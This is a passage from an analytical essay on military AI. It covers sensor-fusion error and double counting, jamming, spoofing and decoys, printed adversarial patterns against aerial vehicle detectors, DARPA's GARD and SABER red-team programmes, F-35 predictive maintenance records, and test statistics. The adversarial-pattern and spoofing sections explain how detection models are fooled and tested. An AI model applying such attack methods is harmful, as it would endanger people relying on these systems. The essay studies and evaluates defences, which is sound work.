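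A fusion system must first determine which reports concern the same object. It adjusts them to a common time, because a truck at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in the ten seconds between a radar measurement and a video frame. It then compares the distance between the reported positions with their expected error. If each report has a standard deviation of 10 metres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 metres. Two reports 25 metres apart differ by 1.8 standard deviations, so they could well concern the same truck. A common rule rejects any match beyond three standard deviations. This method can easily merge vehicles parked close together, such as two launchers 15 metres apart, into one symbol.

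The system then averages the matched positions, giving each a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the result follows from:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

For two reports with 10 metres each, σ is √50, or about 7 metres.

Now suppose the second report is a copy of the first, relayed by an allied headquarters under a new reference number. Averaging the two gives the same position, so the true standard deviation is still 10 metres, but the software shows 7. A hundred copies would reduce the displayed figure to 1 metre without any new observation of the truck.

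This false precision also affects later matches. If an independent sensor then reports the truck 40 metres from the estimated position, again with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the difference is 2.8 standard deviations under the true uncertainty, and the software would accept the match. But the difference is 3.3 standard deviations when the software uses the false 7 metres, so it rejects the report that could have corrected the position, or shows a second truck.

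Identities combine through odds:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio₁ × likelihood ratio₂

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a report occurs when the vehicle is a launcher than when it is something else. A detector that labels 90 per cent of launchers and 10 per cent of other vehicles as launchers has a ratio of 9. If one vehicle in ten on this road is a launcher, the prior probability is 0.1 and the odds are 1 to 9. The first report raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A second, independent report raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds no information, so its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.5. Software that counts the copy as independent would show the commander 0.9 instead.

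Calibration matters here too, because the ratio of 9 is reliable only in the conditions where it was measured. If the detector in fog labels 60 per cent of launchers and 30 per cent of other vehicles as launchers, the ratio falls to 2, and two independent reports raise the probability only to 0.31.

Copies are hard to avoid in a system with as many data feeds as Maven. One satellite picture could arrive as an image, an analyst's comment, an ally's report that cites the comment, and a language model's summary of that report. Sources that aren't copies can still be partly dependent, such as detectors trained on some of the same pictures or reviewers who rely on the same database entry.

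### Covariance intersection

The most direct remedy is to give every observation an identifier that stays with it through each relay and summary, so that software can discard duplicates. This fails when someone retypes a report or an ally removes the identifier to protect a source. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a cautious way to combine positions whose dependence is unknown:

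P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P [ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the reported positions, and P₁ and P₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe the error in each direction. The software chooses ω between 0 and 1, usually to minimize the resulting uncertainty. Because the two weights add up to 1, shared information isn't counted twice. If P₁ and P₂ don't understate the errors in the reports, the combined covariance won't understate the error in the result, however the reports depend on each other.

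The method loses precision when the reports are independent. Two reports with errors of 10 metres combine to give an error of 10 metres instead of 7. The method works better when sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has an error of 5 metres east to west and 20 metres north to south, and another has the reverse. With ω at 0.5, the combined error is about 6.9 metres in both directions, compared with 4.9 metres if the software could safely assume independence. A similar rule for identity raises each likelihood ratio to the power of its weight. In the launcher example, two ratios of 9 then count as one, and the probability stays at 0.5.

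A sensible design would use the ordinary fusion formula where identifiers prove that reports have separate origins, and covariance intersection everywhere else. Neither method protects against a false report with a very small stated error. If a spoofed source gives a position with a stated error of 1 metre, both methods will give it more weight than a genuine report with a stated error of 10 metres.

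### Interference and deception

| Method | Effect on the sensor | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Noise drowns out a radar echo, video link or navigation signal | Gaps, frozen video and ageing tracks |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | A receiver computes a plausible but false position or time | Correct labels in the wrong place |
| Decoy | The sensor measures a real object of the wrong kind | A confident but false "launcher" |
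| Camouflage | The vehicle's outline, contrast or heat changes | No box, or the wrong type of vehicle |
| Adversarial pattern | Printed shapes and colours exploit a weakness in a model | A missing or wrong label on a vehicle that people can see |

Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming, which users usually notice because something stops working. If a false signal shifts a drone's computed position by 300 metres, the computed position of every vehicle in its video shifts by the same distance, while the detector's scores stay as high as before. A second drone that receives the same false signal may make the same error and so appear to confirm the wrong positions.

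A detector that labels a good decoy as a launcher has matched its appearance correctly, so training it on more pictures of launchers won't help much. The fusion system needs evidence of something the decoy lacks, such as engine heat, tracks in the mud or radio traffic.

### Physical trials

Ordinary camouflage seems to limit automatic targeting in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate with no published test behind it, but it fits the TNO result, and someone who sells such systems has little reason to understate their performance.

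The evidence for adversarial patterns in the field is much weaker. To make one, an attacker repeatedly adjusts an image to lower a model's score for the real object, then prints the result. In many published successes, researchers only pasted the pattern into a digital picture. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) built the limits of printing into the design. They measured which colours their printer could produce, restricted the pattern to the size of a vehicle's roof, and removed detail too fine for a camera to capture from altitude.

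Shrestha and colleagues then put the printed pattern on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without it, under three kinds of lighting. At full scale, 21 of the pairs fell within the simulated heights of 19 to 63 metres, and the pattern did not hide the vehicle in any of them. Zero successes in 21 trials gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3 per cent. As they acknowledge, this doesn't exclude the 12.1 per cent success rate from the simulation. The real limit may be higher, because the 21 pairs came from only seven independent poses, and seven failures in seven trials would give an upper limit of about 35 per cent. The pattern did hide the vehicle in one pair, taken at closer range than the simulated heights.

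Shrestha and colleagues also compared each pattern in the simulation with a control object of the same size. For the object detectors, between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from having an object on the roof, regardless of its pattern. Without this control, evaluators can attribute to a pattern an effect that a plain sheet would also have had. The simulated success rate against one model that outlines vehicles also fell with height, from 69.1 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

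Other recent trials were similarly small. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used patterns on 1:24 scale models of an Audi. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) placed a 180-millimetre printed car in front of projected photographs. On one of its two image collections, the stronger kind of camouflage kept every detection score below 0.22, but there were too few pictures for a reliable accuracy figure. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on designing clothing to hide soldiers from drones, criticises existing patterns that fool models because people notice them easily.

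On this evidence, an armed force should worry about nets and branches before computed patterns. The trials can't rule out that a well-funded state has made such patterns work by testing them on full-size vehicles and keeping the results secret, especially if it has captured a working detector.

### GARD and SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has run two programmes on such attacks. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected only against attacks their designers had defined in advance. Its example was an altered stop sign that a person would still read correctly but a model took for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

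GARD's most lasting products were tools for testing. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed on which researchers can repeatedly test a defence against known attacks. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. Executive Gov adds that GARD used a public image set of physical patch attacks. The programme was due to end in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of its tools had gone to CDAO.

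These tools test models rather than whole systems in the field. DARPA's *SABER*, a page on the successor programme, states that no one had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems remained largely unknown. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to test ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives the programme 24 months.

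According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER begins with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles and another nine with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, argues that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings, which an enemy can also manipulate. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) accordingly tells the red team to consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. The red team will also receive different amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

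In February 2026 DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems that covers physical attacks, attacks on AI models, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER results.

*DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes an earlier allied trial, held in South Australia in late 2023, in which Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles. An American official called the red teaming rigorous, but the account doesn't give the number of vehicles that failed.

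### Defences and their limits

A force can combine sensors that fail for different reasons. Fog blinds a camera but affects many radars much less, and a pattern painted to fool a camera produces no heat of its own for a thermal sensor to detect. How much the combination helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' reports. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 20 per cent of launchers and each wrongly flag 5 per cent of other vehicles, with independent errors. If a report from either sensor is enough to flag a vehicle, the system misses only 4 per cent of launchers but wrongly flags 9.75 per cent of other vehicles. If both sensors must agree, it wrongly flags only 0.25 per cent of other vehicles but misses 36 per cent of launchers.

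| Rule | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |

An enemy has to defeat only one sensor under either rule, by fooling it with a decoy if one detection is enough or by hiding a launcher from it if both sensors must agree. The sensors' errors are also often less independent than assumed in the table, because both may take their position and time from the same satellite-navigation receiver.

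Consistency checks compare a report with what is physically possible. A truck can't move three kilometres in ten seconds, and a drone's satellite position should agree with its inertial sensors, which estimate movement from acceleration and rotation. These checks catch sudden jumps. But inertial estimates drift, so the checks must allow larger differences over time. If the tolerance has grown to 60 metres after half an hour, a false shift of 50 metres will pass. The checks also can't expose a false picture whose parts all agree, such as a replica launcher parked where a real one might stand.

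Out-of-distribution alarms measure how much an input differs from the training data, and the European Defence Agency recommends them for systems in use. Such an alarm might have warned Maven's users in the Philippines that jungle was unfamiliar to the model. It is much less useful against a decoy, which succeeds by looking familiar. An alarm that goes off wrongly on 1 per cent of frames will do so 18 times a minute in video with 30 frames a second, and users will soon switch it off. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several unusual frames in a row, but this delays the warning.

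Developers can also train a detector on examples of attacks, as the TNO team did with camouflage. The European Defence Agency notes that such defences have worked against particular classes of attack, but that none covers every class and some reduce performance. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, want adversarial testing to begin in 2026 and 2027 because many of the relevant methods are proven only in civilian settings.

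When these defences raise an alarm, the system needs a safe mode. A detector might stop assigning labels and pass plain video to an analyst, and a drone might fly home on its inertial sensors. But an enemy who learns what triggers the safe mode can trigger it deliberately. If jamming sends every drone home, the enemy has removed them all without shooting any down, and a robotic vehicle that stops in the open is an easy target. Passing all the video to analysts also fails if the unit has reduced its staff because it normally relies on the detector.

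A system is better if it can lose one input and keep working with the rest. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that off-road vehicles in DARPA's RACER programme crossed difficult terrain in late 2025 without GPS or a planned route. Jamming or spoofing GPS should therefore have little effect on how such a vehicle steers. The vehicle still depends on its cameras and lidar, and smoke or dust can degrade both at once.

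## Predictive maintenance

Armed forces also put sensors inside their own equipment to predict which parts will soon fail. An enemy can rarely use decoys against these sensors, but failures are still hard to predict because forces work to prevent them and so have few examples to learn from.

### Three ways to time a repair

GAO's *Military Readiness*, a December 2022 review of predictive maintenance, compares three ways to maintain a tyre. If mechanics replace it only after it bursts, the failure can damage the suspension, injure people and leave the crew far from a workshop. If they follow a schedule, they replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. With predictive maintenance, they use sensor readings and the history of earlier tyres to decide when to replace it.

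One vehicle can combine repair after failure, scheduled maintenance and predictive maintenance. Waiting for a cabin lamp to fail does little harm. A schedule is easy to plan around, but it wastes sound parts and misses those that wear out early. Predictive maintenance needs data links, analysis and trained mechanics, and it is worthwhile only if the forecasts are good. It does not always need AI, as GAO notes, because a fixed limit on a temperature reading can also give useful warning.

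### From vibration to a removed part

A sensor on a helicopter gearbox measures vibration thousands of times a second. Software splits the signal into frequencies, because particular faults produce particular frequencies. If the fixed outer ring of a ball bearing has a crack, each ball that rolls over it causes a small knock. In a simple bearing, the number of knocks per second is:

f = (N / 2) × r × (1 − d/D)

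N is the number of balls, r is the shaft's rotations per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. With 10 balls, 100 rotations per second and a d/D of 0.2, the crack causes 400 knocks per second. Once the software has corrected for speed and load, growing vibration at that frequency is evidence of a cracked ring.

A model turns such readings into one of two kinds of forecast. A failure warning gives the probability that the part will fail within a set period, such as the next 50 flying hours. A remaining-life forecast estimates how long the part will last. Suppose a bearing's wear index has reached 5, engineers consider 8 unsafe, and the index is rising by 0.1 per flying hour. The bearing has about 30 hours left. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.15, it has between 20 and 40 hours left. A planner needs to see that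 range before assigning the helicopter to 25 hours of flying.

If the forecast crosses a threshold, the software alerts the mechanics. They inspect or remove the part, and a workshop examines any part they remove. The results should then go back into the records so that developers can correct the model.

### Why the records are hard to learn from

A model is hard to test as well as to train when failures are rare. If a detector catches 9 of the 10 failures in a test set, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

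Scheduled replacement also hides how long parts would have lasted. Suppose mechanics replace 100 gearboxes at 1,000 hours unless they fail sooner, and five fail after an average of 600 hours. The lifetimes of the other 95 are "censored", meaning we know only that each would have been at least 1,000 hours. A developer who looked only at the failures would conclude that gearboxes last 600 hours on average. If the failure rate is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of failures divided by total running time, which is 5 / (5 × 600 + 95 × 1,000), or one failure per 19,600 hours.

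But nobody has observed a gearbox after 1,000 hours, and many parts start to wear out at some age. These records therefore can't show that extending the interval to 1,500 hours would be safe, though such extensions would often save the most money. To find out, engineers need bench tests, or a gradual extension with close inspection.

Miscoded entries can also teach a model the wrong cause of a failure. According to Defense-Aerospace's *F-35 Program Massages Flight Test Results*, in mid-2013 the office that runs the F-35 fighter programme reclassified every broken nut-plate, an anchor that holds an access panel, from a design fault to damage by technicians. One of the aircraft's headline reliability figures rose at once, although the hardware had not changed. A model trained on those codes would attribute broken nut-plates to technicians rather than to the design.

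Some faults never enter the records. Pilots sometimes have to reset the F-35's mission systems in flight, but the logistics software can't log these resets automatically and pilots underreport them, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a report on fiscal 2025 by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). The reliability figures therefore miss much of the systems' instability.

The manufacturer may also control the data or the engineering information needed to interpret them, much as a supplier can control a model. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the government's limited access to technical data has hindered the programme for years. For example, maintainers lack the data to repair some corrosion without the contractor's help.

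### The F-35's electronic records

These problems combine in the F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). Its designers wanted it to collect data from each aircraft and predict part failures. An earlier DOT&E assessment describes how servers at each squadron process those data to identify faults and track the remaining life of critical components, especially in the engine.

About 1,000 of the F-35's roughly 50,000 parts need an electronic logbook, according to *Defense Department Improves 'Ready for Issue' Rate for F-35 Parts* (Lopez, 2020). The logbook records a part's history and remaining life, and a part without one does not count as ready to install. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2020), a hearing record, cites an inspector general's finding that more than 15,000 spare parts lacked a logbook over three years. The inspector general estimated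 that the extra labour cost more than $300 million between 2015 and 2018. The parts were genuine, and witnesses knew of no accident caused by a missing logbook. But mechanics had to reconstruct histories by hand, which took time and introduced errors into the data that maintenance forecasts depend on.

The Pentagon identified nine points in a part's life at which its record could fail, so supplying every new part with a logbook would not have solved the whole problem. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) found that wrong or missing data in ALIS also sometimes grounded aircraft that were fit to fly.

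These figures are now old. At three bases, the share of parts that arrived ready to install rose from about 43 per cent in February 2020 to 83 per cent in June. In January 2020 the Pentagon had announced plans to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), promising the first instalment for the whole fleet by the end of 2021. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, received a $47.6 million order that still included work on the transition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). Two months later the Pentagon showed GAO that it had begun to measure how ODIN affects the fleet's readiness. GAO closed its recommendation on that basis, which confirms that a process exists but not that the records have become accurate.

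Access also remains a problem. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025) reports that Lockheed Martin controls ALIS, and that 12 of the 24 government representatives overseeing its work at F-35 bases had trouble accessing the systems or data they needed. One representative could not carry out 60 percent of their oversight duties without full access to ALIS. Almost none of the 24 tracked how often squadrons took parts from one F-35 to repair another. Each swap can corrupt a forecast unless the part's history moves with it.

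### Why most warnings can be false

Even with perfect records, most warnings from a seemingly accurate detector can be false, as in the screening of models for backdoors. In an example with the same invented rates, 10 of 1,000 parts will fail within the next 50 flying hours, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Will fail | Sound | Total |
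|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| No warning | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 15 per cent of the warnings are right, because there are 99 sound parts for every failing one. Mechanics who find nothing wrong with five out of six flagged parts will probably start to ignore the warnings.

Something like this may have happened with ALIS in its earlier years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* quotes a congressman who had visited F-35 maintainers and reported an "80-percent false-positive rate". He more likely meant that 80 per cent of the warnings were wrong than that the system flagged 80 per cent of sound parts, which is the term's strict meaning. A detector could have that share of wrong warnings while flagging fewer than one sound part in twenty.

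At the other extreme, an airline told GAO that more than 95 per cent of its predictive prompts were valid. With the failure rate and detection rate in the example, a detector could reach 95 per cent only if it flagged at most about one in 2,000 sound parts. The airline may monitor parts that fail more often, or may count a prompt as valid if the part shows any visible wear. The figure also excludes failures that came without a prompt.

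A second check can remove most of the false warnings. If mechanics test the 59 flagged parts with another method that also catches 90 per cent of failing parts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones, about 8 true warnings and 2 or 3 false ones remain. About 77 per cent of warnings are then right, but the two checks together miss nearly 2 of the 10 failures instead of 1. This calculation assumes that the two methods make independent errors, which is unlikely if both use the same vibration sensor.

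### How costs set the threshold

A warning that is right 15 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on. If p is the probability that a part will fail, F the cost of that failure and R the cost of removing the part early, removal is cheaper when:

p × F > R, or p > R / F

Suppose removing a component costs $20,000 in parts, labour and lost flying. Mechanics should remove it when its probability of failure exceeds 10 per cent if a failure costs $200,000, or 1 per cent if a failure costs $2 million. These thresholds work only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated.

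The next table compares three invented settings of one detector on the same 1,000 parts. The costs are in millions of dollars and include every removal and every missed failure.

| Setting | Failures caught | Sound parts removed | Failure costs $0.2m | Failure costs $2m | Failure costs $5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 | 200 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Middle | 9 | 50 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
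| Strict | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 20.2 |
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

Each setting is the cheapest at one of the three failure costs. When failures cost little, the sensitive setting is worse than having no detector. Developers therefore cannot choose the right threshold from accuracy figures alone, and a threshold that suits a cooling fan could be deadly if used for a rotor gearbox.

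The costs also change with circumstances. When a squadron has no spare, removing a sound part grounds an aircraft until a replacement arrives, so R can rise tenfold overnight. In war, a commander may accept a higher risk of failure in order to keep more aircraft flying. Whoever changes the threshold for that reason should record the decision, because the crews bear the extra risk.

### What the American services have measured

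The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found limited progress. The services had fitted sensors to many aircraft and some vehicles, but they did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. GAO took this last finding from a June 2022 audit by the DoD Inspector General.

The services did report successes to GAO. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander believed the warning may have saved the two people on board. The services also claimed successes across whole fleets.

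| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Blackhawk | $215 million avoided and 5,324 maintenance hours redirected over six years |
| Army CH-47 Chinook | $24 million avoided and 6,237 hours redirected |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
| Marine Corps amphibious vehicles | 32 per cent less downtime after 18 months |
| Eight Air Force C-5 transports | 84 hours of unscheduled work and $1.2 million avoided in under two years |

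The Apache case is persuasive because mechanics found a physical fault. The savings are weaker evidence because "avoided" costs are estimates of what a service would have spent without the forecasts, and the estimates seem to rest on different methods. The savings come to about $3,800 per redirected hour for the Chinook and about $40,000 for the Blackhawk, though savings on parts might explain some of that gap. Army aviation officials told GAO that they lacked the specific measure and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had improved readiness.

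The Navy had gone furthest in measuring results. One of its goals was to reduce repairs after failure to 20 per cent of all maintenance on the F/A-18 fighter. However, a unit could meet that target without preventing any failures. If it makes 40 repairs after failures and 60 scheduled ones, the share is 40 per cent. If it also removes 100 sound parts because of false warnings, the share falls to 20 per cent with as many failures as before. The Navy should also count failures per flying hour, and its later plans do include mean time between failures.

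GAO made 16 recommendations, and seven were still open in its January 2026 update, including six that it lists under metrics or monitoring. The Navy has completed all of its recommendations. It has had a dashboard and annual reporting for predictive maintenance since April 2025, though GAO's update doesn't include the results. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had not finished their metrics, and the Army expected to work on its metrics possibly in 2027. More than three years after the review, there was little public evidence that the savings were real.

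Availability figures can't fill that gap. The share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. But officials blamed the fall on a lack of spare parts, corrosion and new aircraft that arrived with unfinished software. The 2022 review had also excluded the F-35. Correctly forecasting that a canopy will fail is of limited use if there is no replacement. In September 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 sustainment* reported that readiness had surged during operations against Iran and linked this to maintainers getting the supplies and support they needed.

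Better forecasts could help with the supply of parts. F-35 programme officials told GAO that maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, instead of using available data to predict when to order. Availability records also need checking, since contractors' fees can depend on them. Government Executive (2019) quotes an audit that found "inflated and unverified" availability hours for the Air Force's version of the F-35.

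Comparable public measurements from other countries appear to be scarce. Britain, Italy, Australia and other F-35 operators use the same supply chain, so faulty part records can affect them too. But GAO's availability figures cover only American aircraft, and British or Italian squadrons may do better or worse.

### Evidence for relying on a forecast

A force should first run the model without acting on its forecasts. Mechanics keep to the existing schedule, and engineers later compare the recorded forecasts with what happened. This exposes large errors at little risk, although it can't show what would happen to parts left in service beyond their scheduled replacement.

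The next step is to compare aircraft maintained according to the forecasts with similar aircraft kept on the old schedule. The aircraft should preferably be assigned at random, because commanders tend to give new tools to their best-run units. When failures are rare, the comparison requires many parts. The force would need about 4,700 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 10 failures per 1,000 parts to 5, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A small fleet could pool several years of data, or measure something more common, such as unscheduled removals.

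Engineers must also inspect the parts that mechanics remove after a warning. A removed part can no longer fail in service, so the repair log can't show whether the warning was correct. Inspectors have to open the part, such as a gearbox, to find out, and they should preferably not know what the model predicted. They should also examine a sample of unflagged parts, such as those that reached their scheduled replacement, to find damage that the model missed. Without these inspections, retraining the model on the removals it prompted would count every false warning as a prevented failure.

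The records need protection. A live database showing that 14 of a squadron's 24 aircraft are waiting for the same pump would help an enemy decide when to attack and which warehouse to hit first, whereas fleet averages in an annual report would be of little help. An intruder who could alter the data might also ground sound aircraft, as ALIS sometimes did by accident, or suppress a genuine warning. In fiscal 2025 the F-35's testers carried out only three of nine scheduled cyber tests, and DOT&E reports that they found further weaknesses. The office wants the programme to verify its fixes in ALIS before moving the software to ODIN.

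Inspectors who can't see the maintenance data can't check the contractor's claims. Limiting each person's access to the data their role requires would ease this conflict between secrecy and inspection. A mechanic needs the history of one aircraft, and a model developer needs years of readings without unit names or locations. Very few people need the current state of the whole fleet. Vehicles near the front should also store their readings until they can send them safely, because a tank may reveal its position by transmitting.

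## Testing and what it says about the field

A force can test a maintenance model on its own helicopters in peacetime, in conditions close to those of actual use. It can't do the same with a launcher detector, because enemy vehicles, jamming and decoys are mostly absent until a war begins. Testers therefore have to use trials held under other conditions to infer how the detector will perform in war.

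### From held-out pictures to live operations

Testers usually begin by running the model alone on test data held out of training. A detector can process 10,000 pictures in minutes, so testers can compare terrains, add blur and repeat everything after each update. This exposes a weak model quickly. But the pictures arrive complete and on time, so the test can't expose a radio link that delays video by eight seconds or a map that shows boxes in the wrong place.

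Such faults appear when engineers test the model connected to its camera, radio, computer and display. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the American drone maker Anduril once paused a demonstration of its Altius drone because a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed this fault.

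Trials with users add people who misread a display, ignore a warning or find a use the designers never considered. In April 2026 a US Air Force experimental unit tried Anduril's YFQ-44A, a prototype uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Defense Daily's *Air Combat Command’s EOU Tests Anduril’s YFQ-44A* quotes the company calling the trial "operator-driven experimentation", intended to shape tactics before the aircraft enters service. In a second exercise in July the jet flew several sorties a day, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says 2nd CCA Exercise With Air Combat Command’s EOU Featured Multiple*. That suggests crews could service and relaunch it quickly, but a sortie count doesn't measure how well the software flew the mission.

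In an operational test, an ordinary unit carries out a realistic mission against people who play the enemy. The manufacturer's engineers should not be there to restart the software. The test can show whether soldiers with average training can keep the system powered and finish the job at a normal pace, and what happens when an opponent notices a drone's route and moves a launcher. Such tests are expensive, so a programme may run only 20 missions. Only monitoring in service shows how the system performs against the real enemy, and by then any errors already affect real decisions.

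A system can pass some of these stages and look more mature than it is. Browne and Bailey criticise the Pentagon's nine-step Technology Readiness Level scale for this reason. A system reaches level 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment, but its model may still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

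p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or almost 600 days at five trials a day. If one trial fails, the number of trials required rises to about 4,740.

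In July 2026 the YFQ-44A carried out the Air Force's first live-fire test with an aircraft of its class (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). One success, taken alone, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. Engineers also have evidence from component tests and earlier flights, but they have to present it, because the single shot adds little to it.

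The formula also requires independent trials. Pictures from one flight have the same weather and light, and often show the same vehicle. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pictures per flight and ρ is the correlation between results within a flight. With 3,000 pictures from 30 flights and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, so the pictures are equivalent to about 144 independent trials. If the detector makes no mistakes on them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2 per cent, instead of the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent trials would give.

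### When the field differs from the test

Even 2,995 independent trials support a conclusion only about conditions like those in the trials. Suppose that a detector fails in 1 per cent of cases in the tested conditions, that 10 per cent of cases in the field lie outside those conditions, and that it fails in 30 per cent of these. The field rate is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039

The system fails in 3.9 per cent of cases in the field, almost four times the rate in the test report. If developers cut the failure rate in the tested conditions from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the field rate would fall only to 3.1 per cent. If they instead halved the share of untested cases by extending their data and tests to some of them, the field rate would fall to about 2.5 per cent, even with the tested rate still at 1 per cent.

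Nobody knows before a war what share of cases will fall outside the tested conditions (10 per cent here) or how often the detector will fail in them (30 per cent here), and an enemy will try to increase both. If the enemy discovers that the detector fails under wet netting and covers more vehicles with it, raising the share of cases outside the tested conditions to 40 per cent, the failure rate in the field reaches 12.6 per cent.

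Anduril has acknowledged a drop of this kind. Its Altius drone and smaller reconnaissance drone, Ghost, performed poorly early in the war in Ukraine, where the company says electronic warfare reduced many drones' effective hit rates to 10 to 15 per cent. Anduril redesigned Ghost using Ukrainian feedback, and says the resulting Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in the US government's electronic warfare tests.

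### Choosing scenarios

Testers can reduce the untested share of the operating envelope by working through it systematically. If a detector has to handle four terrains, four kinds of weather, three times of day, three heights, three levels of camouflage and three states of the radio link, there are 1,296 combinations. Sixty trials of each would take 77,760 flights.

A smaller test design includes every pair of conditions at least once, such as forest with fog, or dusk with a weak link. About 20 well-chosen scenarios can do that here. They will often expose a fault that appears whenever two conditions occur together, but they can miss one that requires three conditions. They are also far too few to estimate a failure rate.

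Testers can sample difficult conditions more heavily than they occur and still estimate the overall failure rate by weighting each condition's failure rate by how often the unit will meet that condition. If the test report lists the failure rate for each condition, the unit's staff can recalculate the overall rate for a foggier region without new trials.

Good field data are expensive to collect. Dstl's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes a 2025 trial at Portland Harbour in which around 200 scientists, service members, industry staff and foreign partners recorded visual, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft over five days. These recordings let testers compare several models on the same scene. But the announcement contains no accuracy figures, and five days in one English harbour can cover only a small part of the conditions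 in which a navy operates.

### Simulation and its validation

Simulators can run scenarios that a force can't afford to fly. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to build statistical confidence.

Running a simulation many times can make its results look more precise than they are. If a simulated drone fails in 500 of 100,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 0.5 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. That standard error covers only chance variation between runs, not mistakes in the simulator, such as dust that looks too uniform or an enemy who never changes tactics.

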